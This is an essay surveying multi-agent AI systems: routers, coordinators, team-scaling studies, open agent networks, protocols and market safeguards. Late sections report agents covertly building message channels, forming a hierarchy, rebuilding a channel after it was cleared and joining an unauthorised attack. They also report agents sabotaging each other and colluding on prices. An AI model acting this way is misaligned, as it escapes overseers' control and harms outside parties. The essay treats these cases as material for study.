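Drexler expected development services to turn general techniques into narrow products. In this method, narrow models are an intermediate stage in making a general one, and customers never use them. Developers deliberately combine the abilities of several specialist models into one, so this is also an example of a bundle becoming a single system. But the method does not require the merged model to hold a goal after it has finished a task.

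### Routers that sort by difficulty

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned at length. The choice depended on how complex the request was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought. The subject of the request mostly didn't matter, because both models could handle topics as different as flights and medicine.

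The savings can be large. If the fast model costs 1 cent per request and the slow one 10 cents, and the router sends a fifth of requests to the slow one, the average cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 cents. But the difficulty of a request isn't always visible. For the customer with a blood clot, for example, "Window or aisle?" is a harder question than it looks. The fast model might still get it right if it has the medical records, whereas the old calendar service could never have answered it. So a mistake by a router between fast and slow models usually leads to a worse answer, rather than to no answer at all, as can happen with narrow services.

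Companies also route requests by risk. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous requests and pass the ones they flag to an older model. On one engineering and science test, they flagged 5% of requests for Claude Opus 5 and 42% for Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. This routing divides requests between two general models and limits which abilities a customer can use on a given subject.

### What a narrow role limits

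In the travel bundle that Drexler's report suggested, turning the calendar service into a booking service meant training a new model. If both services run on the same general model, the change takes a few lines of text and access to the airline's system. Barnett's arithmetic therefore applies to widening a role as well as to creating one. The cost of training new models used to keep services narrow even when nobody was trying to. Companies now have a financial reason to add duties to a service they already have, so keeping it narrow takes deliberate effort.

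Instructions are the weakest way to keep a general model to a narrow task. A company can instruct its booking service to discuss only flights, and this usually works, but the underlying model still contains information about blood clots, contracts and computer security. An unusual or deliberately misleading request may bring out abilities that the company never meant to offer.

Ordinary software around the model can set firmer limits. It can give the booking service only the cities, dates and price limit, cap its spending at the price of one ticket, and accept nothing from it except a completed booking form. It can also erase the model's working memory after each booking, so no plan carries over to the next. The model's knowledge stays the same, but it receives much less information and has fewer ways to act. These limits have drawbacks, as the blood clot example showed.

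A separate service can also check the first one's work. Even a second copy of the same model may help. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter reported that after a manipulative prompt led GPT-4 to produce rule-breaking text, a fresh GPT-4 session without that prompt could recognise the violation. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so a checker from another company is safer.

All these limits depend on what the model is connected to as well as on the model itself. If the booking service can run code, send emails and message the records service, little except the instruction to book only flights stops it from doing other tasks.

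## Teams of models under a coordinator

Engineers now connect general models to one another as well as to tools. Usually one model divides up a task, others work on the pieces, and the first assembles the results. People design how these teams coordinate, so it is fairly easy to see which part does each job and to measure whether the team beats a single model.

### Two early designs

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one of the first such systems, Hearsay-II, in the 1970s. It answered spoken requests for computer science articles and had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It combined narrow programs that each handled one aspect of speech. One divided the sound into segments, others proposed syllables or words, and another checked whether a string of words was grammatical. The programs communicated only through a blackboard, a shared store where each could read the others' guesses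 and add its own. If one program proposed the word "articles", another might predict that "about" came next and check the sound for it.

In Hearsay-II, several programs were usually ready to act at once, so a scheduler gave each possible action a numerical rating and ran the most promising one first. The scheduler did this without understanding any English. Sperber later described a similar competition among the modules of the mind.

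Hearsay-II interpreted about 90% of its test sentences correctly. Harpy, a rival system from the same university, reached about 95% with a single network that combined sounds, words and grammar. Hearsay-II also remained narrow. Its blackboard and scheduler enabled its specialists to interpret speech together, but not to do anything else.

In 2023, researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft built HuggingGPT, a system in which ChatGPT plans tasks and calls narrow expert models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In one example, a user supplies a photograph of a boy and asks for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, and a spoken description of the new picture. ChatGPT divides the request into finding the boy's pose, drawing the girl, describing the new picture and reading the description aloud. It chooses a model for each subtask based on the models'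 written descriptions, passes results from one model to the next, and writes the final reply.

HuggingGPT could do more than any one of its expert models, and it could handle combinations of tasks that nobody had planned for. But this flexibility came from ChatGPT, which was already a general model. The experts supplied abilities that ChatGPT lacked at the time, such as drawing and speech, and general models have since acquired many of these themselves.

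### One research task from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which the coordinator and the models it directs are all general models. One task it handled was naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

The lead agent, a Claude model, first plans the search. It saves the plan to a separate memory, because it can take in only 200,000 tokens at once and might otherwise lose the plan partway through. It then starts several subagents, also Claude models, and might give each a share of the companies. Each subagent receives an objective, an answer format, advice on which tools to use, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search at the same time without seeing one another's work, and return only their findings. The lead agent combines these and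 starts more subagents if something is missing. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

The team found the board members, while a single agent running one search at a time failed. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

Anthropic's teams also use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times). On a different test, of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. So some of the 90.2% gain probably came from using more tokens and not from good coordination. But the separate contexts helped the team use those tokens, because together the subagents could read more than would fit in one model's context.

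Delegation was difficult in Anthropic's research system. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. Even then, the lead agent couldn't redirect its subagents while they were working.

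Separate contexts can also bring back the encapsulation that general models removed. Suppose the travel company used a team like this for the wedding trip, and the lead agent instructed a subagent to find which prescriptions would run out in June. The subagent would find the blood clot in the records and have enough medical knowledge to recognise that it made long flights risky. But it wouldn't have any information about the flight. If it reported only the prescriptions, the lead agent wouldn't receive the information about the clot. The lead agent could avoid this by requesting anything that might affect a long journey, but it would first have to recognise the need to do so.

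Anthropic's lead agent does most of the jobs of a coordination layer for the length of one task. It creates new parts, though these are only more copies of a model with new instructions. It also holds a goal, and the engineers designed the system so that work towards that goal could survive interruptions. The system saves the agent's plan, can resume after an error, and alerts the agent when a tool is failing so that the agent can adapt. These features make research more reliable, and they would also help a team of models pursue a goal for months if someone gave it a task with no natural end, such as looking after a customer's travel.

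### A blackboard of language models

An orchestrator must know what each helper can do before assigning work. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, removed this requirement by reviving the blackboard architecture. Their system answers questions that require finding the right data in a large, disorganised collection of files. A language model first sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets its own helper, which studies some or all of its files in advance, and another helper searches the web.

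When the main agent needs wildfire statistics, for example, it posts a request on the blackboard without addressing it to anyone. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. The helpers that can contribute send back the names of relevant files and instructions for using them. The main agent then writes a program that computes the answer.

The blackboard system's success rate was 13% to 57% higher than the best alternative's, depending on the test and the model. The alternatives included a team in which a controller assigned the work. The blackboard system's advantage in finding the right files was smaller, at most 9% on a standard measure.

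The helpers work much like the modules in Barrett's enzyme model, which can access everything in a common pool but act only on what fits them. Here, a language model judges what fits, so a request doesn't need to contain the right keywords. A request about the customer's long flight could lead a helper to raise the blood clot, as a broadcast might in a global workspace. However, every helper has to read every request.

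Unlike the programs in Hearsay-II, these helpers can't see one another's replies. This keeps them from influencing each other, but also from building on each other's ideas. The main agent makes all the requests and decides what to do with the replies and when the answer is finished. The blackboard now handles routing, but one general model still does the planning and keeps track of the goal.

### When teams help

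Anthropic compared a team with a single agent that used fewer tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more controlled comparison by giving both the same tools, instructions and total computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In another, an orchestrator directed the agents and checked their work. In a third, the agents debated as equals, and a fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

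| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The best result was in financial analysis, where performance rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with an orchestrator. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

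Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and none has to wait for the others. In the Minecraft tasks, which involve making objects in a video game, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although all of them could see the inventory and looking up the recipe took no time. The team used up its limited computation on messages about these three steps.

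Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held up better than their other findings under stricter statistical tests, but it comes from only six sets of tasks. If it continues to hold, then as single models improve, teams with a fixed budget will stop being useful for many tasks, and people will mostly need them for tasks still too hard for one model.

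The study reports that teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. On average, teams whose members worked separately failed 63.0% of their tasks, 1.18 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents. Teams with an orchestrator failed 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

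Larger teams also spend more effort on coordination. A formula fitted to the study's results, which covered teams of up to nine agents, predicts about 157 rounds of reasoning for a team of ten, compared with about 7 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each of the larger team's rounds has to be very short. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams that develop applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and used more as teams grew beyond that. A larger team is less efficient by this measure but might still be worthwhile if the result was valuable enough.

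### How errors build up

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. Problems with system design, such as agents repeating finished steps or not recognising when to stop, made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% arose between agents. In one case, an agent with access to a phone service had the information that the username had to be a phone number but didn't pass it to its supervisor, which kept trying to log in with the wrong username.

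The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the work properly. One team wrote a chess program and checked that the code ran, but not that it followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall objective raised task success by 15.6%. These teams used models from around the time of GPT-4, so teams of newer models probably fail less often and in different proportions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov saw similar failures in their prediction-market experiment. On one question, a team abandoned a correct minority view after its members criticised one another's forecasts. On another, a chain of agents made a confident forecast because the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

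Even rare errors can ruin a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the team gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose a checker reviews every step, catches 90% of the errors and has them corrected. Errors then remain in 0.1% of steps, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The team could also check only the finished result and start again whenever the checker found a mistake. With the same 90% detection rate, the accepted result would be correct about 85% of the time, but the team would do the whole job 2.3 times on average. A checker that reviewed every step but caught only half the errors, as a copy of the same model might, would raise the chance of success to 61%.

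Real tasks are in some ways more forgiving than the calculation implies, since a good researcher can recover from a false lead. But the calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and real tasks are less forgiving when one vague instruction from an orchestrator misleads every subagent at once.

### How capable the coordinator must be

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to direct tools and other models, including some much stronger than itself. It could call a search engine, run code, or pass part of a problem to a specialised mathematics model or to GPT-5. They rewarded it for correct answers and for following the user's preferences about tools, and penalised it for spending too much money or taking too long. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects.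 The costs below are averages over this test and one other.

| Model in charge | What it could call | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Small model, untrained | Basic tools and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Small model, trained | Basic tools and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
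| GPT-5 | Basic tools and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |

Single general models have since scored far higher than any of these systems, but the comparisons between these results still matter here. Access to stronger models raised the small model's score from 4.7% to 30.6% before it had any training in coordination, so the stronger models must have done most of the difficult reasoning. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. GPT-5 did worse when it could delegate because it gave too much of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini, so being good at answering questions evidently didn't make it good at choosing which model should answer them.

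A coordinator can be even smaller. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained fewer than 20,000 of them. At each turn, it selects one of seven larger models to act as a thinker, which makes the plan, a worker, which carries it out, or a verifier, which decides whether the answer is good enough. The system uses only the small model's choices and discards any text it writes. The team did better than any of its members on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Xu and colleagues conclude that the coordinator "need not be as capable as the underlying agents".

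Kim and colleagues found something similar in a smaller experiment with web research. For all three companies' models, teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents than with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents.

These results show that a simple coordinator is enough when the parts are general, but not that it could make narrow parts general. Hearsay-II had a simple scheduler and narrow parts, and the whole system was narrow. HuggingGPT also had narrow parts, but its coordinator was a general model. TRINITY's coordinator makes only two choices per turn, but the models it chooses can plan, reason and check. Every system here that could handle a wide range of tasks had at least one component that could already do so. This fits Fodor's 1983 argument that closed-off parts can't reason generally by themselves, though a few engineered systems can't prove that a general system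 needs a general component.

Developers have begun to train coordination as a separate skill. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained only the coordinator and left the models that carry out its instructions unchanged. *AgentOrch* (2026) trained five models on examples of complete workflows, which raised the accuracy of their plans for coordinating other components by an average of 12.18 percentage points. A travel company could therefore buy a coordinator and connect it to the company's existing services without retraining them.

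*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which reviews methods published up to May 2026, divides a coordinator's work into five decisions: when to start new agents, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. The last decision matters for agency, but none of the reviewed methods explicitly trains it. Penalties for cost encourage a coordinator to finish sooner, and designers also set fixed limits, such as 50 turns in ToolOrchestra and five in TRINITY. These systems' tasks therefore stay bounded largely because of limits that an engineer can change.

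### Does general intelligence need such a layer?

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, makes a stronger claim for coordination. Chang describes a language model as a vast store of patterns that completes text automatically, and argues that more training on reasoning only makes it better at imitating deliberation. Real deliberation, according to Chang, needs a separate layer with four levels. The lowest selects patterns that suit the task, and the next checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. Of the two levels above, one records commitments and contradictions so that the system can revise its conclusions, and the other coordinates the agents and decides when to assert, revise or refuse an answer.

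Some of Chang's evidence comes from 100 mathematics problems that included false hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, while the much more capable GPT-5.1 did so 11.4% of the time and constructed plausible justifications for it. When a separate judge compared the reasoning with the answer and made the model try again if they conflicted, the rate fell to zero, and the model still accepted 88% of valid hints. This is good evidence that checking helps, but the paper is unclear about the details, since it also gives 11.4% as the proportion of these failures in which the model had already worked out the right answer.

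Chang makes a prediction based on CausalT5k, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. Its easiest level concerns what the evidence shows, and its hardest concerns what would have happened if things had been different. Leading models scored at least 96% on the test's safety measure at the easiest level but only 20% to 75% at the hardest, and GPT-5.2 did worse at the hardest level than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang predicts that larger models and more training on reasoning will never reduce this gap to 10 percentage points or less without an external coordination layer. A single model that reached that threshold without such a layer, on this test or a comparable one, would refute Chang's central claim.

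The prediction is clear, but testing it would show less than the paper's title suggests. The gap might remain because of poor training data on counterfactual questions, and a single model that closed it might be doing the checking internally. OpenAI's o3 learned to check its own programs, and Claude Opus 5 needed no external system for its perfect olympiad score. These results make it hard to believe that reliable reasoning always needs an external layer, but they don't refute the prediction, because the olympiad doesn't test whether a model can resist misleading hints.

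Chang's layer also consists largely of language models that debate and judge one another. If the models can check reasoning when assigned that role, they already had the ability, and the layer contributes by making sure they use it. A layer coordinating narrow services would have far fewer abilities to draw on.

### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work for one agent. In December, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory.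 *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that a team of agents produced the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

OpenAI's team was more than a thousand times larger than any in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Their results concern teams with a fixed amount of computation, so OpenAI's example doesn't contradict them, but it shows how large a team a company can run when it is willing to pay for more computation.

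The number of agents alone doesn't show how much they coordinated. Suppose 10,000 agents each tried a problem once, without communicating, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Copies of one model would probably fail in similar ways, so the real chance would be lower. A long proof may also require coordination, because agents may need to build on each other's partial results.

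Mathematics suits large teams of models because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. The checker catches practically every logical error, so mistakes don't build up, and it can pick out one correct proof from thousands of failures. A travel company has no comparable way to check whether a customer should fly.

A single model can also do a lot of mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

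The mathematics teams provide little evidence about whether narrow parts can combine into something general, because their members were general models. Any one of the 10,000 agents could have attempted the whole Navier–Stokes problem, though it would probably have failed, whereas a syllable program from Hearsay-II couldn't have tried to understand a sentence without the other programs.

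## Open networks of agents without a designer

Each team described so far had a single developer who assembled it and decided how its members would communicate. On an open network, different parties own the agents, and no single party decides which agents work together. A travel company's booking agent might deal with agents from an airline, a hospital and an insurer, each built by different people for their own purposes. A coordination layer among them would have to come from shared technical standards, deals between the agents, or habits that nobody planned.

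### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, think that general capability could first appear in such a network. They start from the observation that AI systems have uneven abilities, so a model may reason at doctoral level and still fail at easy tasks. Agents built on the same model also differ, because developers give them different tools and instructions. For example, software that leads an agent step by step through one kind of work can make it worse at others. Agents with different strengths have a reason to delegate to one another, and cheap specialists can undercut the best general models on price.

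Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a group of agents can do financial analysis although none of its members can. In their example, agent A plans a financial report and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends, and A turns everything into a summary.

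That is true only because the example divides the tools among the agents. A general model that could search, read documents and run code could do every step itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an orchestrated team was much better than a single agent at financial analysis, but the single agent completed about a third of the tasks. The example also includes an orchestrator, which somebody has to supply.

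Tomašev and colleagues think a network might not need an orchestrator, because agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly. General capability could build up gradually, or it could emerge suddenly when a better orchestrator is introduced, possibly by an automated process. Some members of the network could be people. If the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the whole network a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense.

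The hypothesis depends on single agents having large gaps in their abilities, and those gaps are shrinking. The paper puts the limit for most models at software tasks of under three hours, and the leading models have since passed that limit. As an agent becomes more capable, it needs other agents' skills less, but it may still need things that only those agents' owners can provide, such as a seat on a plane or a patient's records.

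### How agents find and hire one another

Two standards make such dealings easier. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to other agents.

With MCP, the owner of a tool runs a program called a server. When an application connects, the server sends a list of its tools, with a description of each in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The model picks a tool from the list, the application sends the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. An airline could offer a flight search this way, and any model that can read the description could use it without special programming.

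With A2A, an agent's owner publishes a "card", a short file that lists the agent's skills and web address and explains how to sign in. Another agent reads the card and sends a request. The agent that receives the request can answer at once or open a task with its own reference number, then report whether the task is in progress, needs more information, has finished or has failed. It returns the result as text, data or a file. Neither agent has to reveal its model, memory or tools. A2A doesn't require a universal directory, so an agent has to get the address from its owner, a registry or another agent.

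The protocols help with two of the six jobs of a coordination layer. Descriptions and cards give the information needed for routing, and standard messages let agents pass on results for one of them to combine. But a model still has to choose the right tool and work out what the results mean together. A2A can track a task for days, but only until the task ends. The protocols don't settle conflicts, plan, hold goals or make new parts. A hospital's agent could follow A2A perfectly and still report the customer's prescriptions without mentioning the blood clot.

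Anthropic reported in December 2025 that more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active and that developers were downloading MCP's software kits over 97 million times a month. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes both protocols as in active use in business software, programming and research. Connecting agents has become easy and common, but these figures don't measure how often agents with different owners work together, since a company can use MCP entirely for its own tools. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult or expensive. If it comes to take very little effort or money, they think the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

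### A threshold for organised roles

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how organisation could appear suddenly. In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go ahead or hold back, like two programmers who want to edit the same file. If both go ahead, each loses 1 point. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2.

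Without roles, the stable outcome is for each agent to choose at random, which gives an average payoff of 2.5. If the agents can use a signal to decide which one leads and which follows, the average rises to 4. In the model, each agent compares its own track record with its partner's, leads if its own seems higher, and follows otherwise. Leading then raises its record further, so leaders tend to remain leaders.

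Old actions fade from the record, however, so small differences between agents may disappear before roles can form. Whether they do depends on the loop gain, which for a single convention about who leads is

Λ = 2 × (β/γ) × η × ((1 − ρ)/σ) × u

Here β is how strongly actions change an agent's record, γ is how fast the record fades, η is the agent's skill at choosing the right action from what it observes, and σ is the noise in its view of other agents' records. The correlation between partners' records, ρ, is 0 for random pairs and −1 when the platform pairs the highest with the lowest. The strength of the convention, u, grows when agents who follow the convention earn more and otherwise decays.

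Differences between agents fade if Λ is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow until the population splits into leaders and followers. Suppose β and γ are equal, σ and u are both 1, and the platform pairs agents at random. An agent that looks at its partner's record once has an η of about 0.40, so Λ is about 0.80 and no roles form. If the platform then displays the records more clearly, so that σ falls to 0.75, Λ rises to 1.06 and roles form, although every agent is as capable as before. Puelma Touzel therefore argues that tests of individual agents wouldn't detect the change.

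Very weak agents can't form stable roles in this model, however well the platform pairs them. With the numbers above, η has to exceed 0.25. Puelma Touzel calls this threshold a cognitive floor, but it depends on σ, β and γ, so clearer or longer-lasting records would lower it. With several conventions, roles can appear one after another, or all at once if the conventions are equally strong.

In the model, the spread of agents' records below the threshold is proportional to 1/(1 − Λ), where Λ is the gain, so it is twice as large at a gain of 0.5 as at zero, and ten times as large at 0.9. Someone with access to the records could use this growth as a warning before any roles formed, but the platform's owner controls that access and has little commercial reason to give it.

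Puelma Touzel derived these results from equations that assume a very large population and honest records. In a simulation of 2,500 agents, roles appeared near the predicted thresholds. The paper uses no experimental data, and Puelma Touzel warns that language models don't make decisions the way its agents do. The claim about tests of individual agents is the most secure, because it holds for any system in which results depend on the connections between agents. The link to patchwork AGI is weaker because the agents in the model settle into leading or following in a simple game without gaining skills, and the population doesn't gain a goal.

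### What happened on Moltbook

The largest public population of agents so far was on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They soon appeared to be founding a religion, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a private language, and many people took this as evidence that the agents were forming a society on their own.

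Li tried to separate what the agents did by themselves from what people told them to do. The software behind most of the agents activated them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans.

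Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% seemed autonomous and 54.8% seemed human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li traced six of the site's most famous episodes to the agents that started them, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous. Four accounts, apparently run together, wrote 32% of all comments. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's supposed 1.5 million agents, and that people could post as any agent.

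Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote a particular post, and Li found no link between timing and signs of human influence in the text. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which would be odd if most agents were running on their own.

The agents' interactions were shallow. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned each other's attention 23 times less often than people do on human social networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that most agents never went back to discussions they had started. According to *Governance by Design* (2026), another study measured a 6.7% success rate on cooperative tasks, so some coordination took place, but most attempts failed. None of these studies describes the network solving a problem that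 a single agent couldn't have solved alone.

### Experiments with groups of models

Moltbook's agents had no particular shared goal, but groups of agents do divide up the work in experiments with a definite task. In the simulation in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents settled into a stable division of labour without a central coordinator, even when they all started with the same skills. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) trained four image models that could get help from one another. Each learned separately which model to use, and they selected the same one as best for 98.3% of images. With eight models, agreement fell to 88%. Routing can therefore arise without a central router, though in this case researchers designed the training that led to it.

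Dividing up work is harder when agents can't see each other. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Christoph Riedl in which ten language models each proposed a number, aiming for a total that matched a hidden target. The models learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten responded to "too high" by subtracting 3, the total would fall by 30 and probably overshoot. The models needed a common aim but different responses, and performance improved only in groups that had both. Their behaviour showed little alignment without special instructions, but became more stable when they were told to think about what the others might do, so much of the coordination came from the person who wrote the prompt.

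Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test of whether coordination helps beyond simply having more agents. Forty-five agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and shared a forum. They specialised without being told to, built their own tools and found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its flaws were in parts of the software that the separate agents weren't supposed to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws per token, so the group's advantage was that it could choose where to look.

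Combining information was much harder. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of the best model, Mythos 5, did so about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models managed only 17% to 36%. The same failure could endanger the customer with the blood clot, because the hospital's agent may never mention the diagnosis, or the other agents may ignore it once they have agreed on a flight.

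Conflicts sometimes got worse without a designer. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. They quickly began to sabotage each other's work. Agents using Mythos 5 agreed to a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or didn't end. In another experiment, agents that shared a limited computer system all constantly requested time to get ahead. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

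### Coordination that nobody intended

Agents that were supposed to work alone have coordinated without anyone planning it. In 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents separately on a very difficult computer-security test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and formed a hierarchy, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 then took part in an unauthorised attack on another company.

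Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, describes how the group organised itself. One agent took over the work of the agent that had started the exchange and came to direct hundreds of others. The agents adopted conventions for identifying themselves, assigning work and stopping one another's actions. This order was fragile, and agents sometimes ignored it or overwrote each other's work. The investigators still judged that the group had achieved results that no single agent could have. They warned that the automated tools they relied on may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

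This group had several parts of a coordination layer that nobody had given it. It routed work, settled some conflicts, made plans, and kept its purpose when individual agents stopped. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI once cleared the agents' message channel without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

But the agents all came from one company and had been given similar tests, so they already had the same goal. OpenAI thinks that training its models to work in teams had made them more likely to look for such channels, so the coordination was unintended but not entirely spontaneous. The case shows that capable agents with a common goal can organise themselves against their developer's wishes. It is much weaker evidence about agents whose owners want different things, and the agents involved were general models, not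 narrow services.

Simon suggests that agents organise when they share a pressing task, which Moltbook's agents lacked. This fits both cases, but a shared task isn't enough. Simon also reports on Silo-Bench, a test that agents can pass only by pooling their separate information. In more than 1,600 runs, they exchanged many messages but often failed to combine the information, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks.

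### Signs of a generally capable network

If a network did become generally capable, people might not learn of it from a product launch or test result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that any group completes and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents work together and look for "intelligence cores", tightly connected groups that stay together from task to task.

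Anthropic's experiment shows how easily the main sign could mislead. The difference between 266 flaws and 21 looked like a new collective ability until the researchers compared the same parts of the software and accounted for the tokens used. A fair test would give one agent the group's tools, information and computing budget, which may be impossible on an open network because owners keep their tools and data private. The map of partnerships is also unreliable, because owners can copy, delete and replace agents at any time.

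These signs also measure capability rather than agency. To detect agency, a monitor would need to check whether a group keeps pursuing an aim after its task ends, or whether it replaces a member that drops out.

### Safeguards built into a market

Tomašev and colleagues propose to control a network mainly through the rules of the market in which its agents trade. The market would be partly closed off from the internet and the financial system, and people would approve actions that affect the outside world. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking a risky job, an agent would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent check found it had behaved harmfully. Agents would also pay for costs they imposed on others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with information that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because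 it would make the database slower and less useful for others. If activity suddenly surged, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market.

Three more layers of safeguards would support these rules. Each agent would have to meet basic standards, such as being easy to interrupt. Human and automated monitors would watch for dangerous patterns. Outside the market, laws would assign liability, require insurance and prevent any group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

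The case for identity checks is strong after Moltbook, where nobody could tell how many independent participants there were. The closed market is harder to achieve, because it is useful only if its results reach the outside world, and each route out could also let something harmful through. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. Monitoring messages would not be enough either. When Anthropic had several agents sell the same product, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they could talk privately. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

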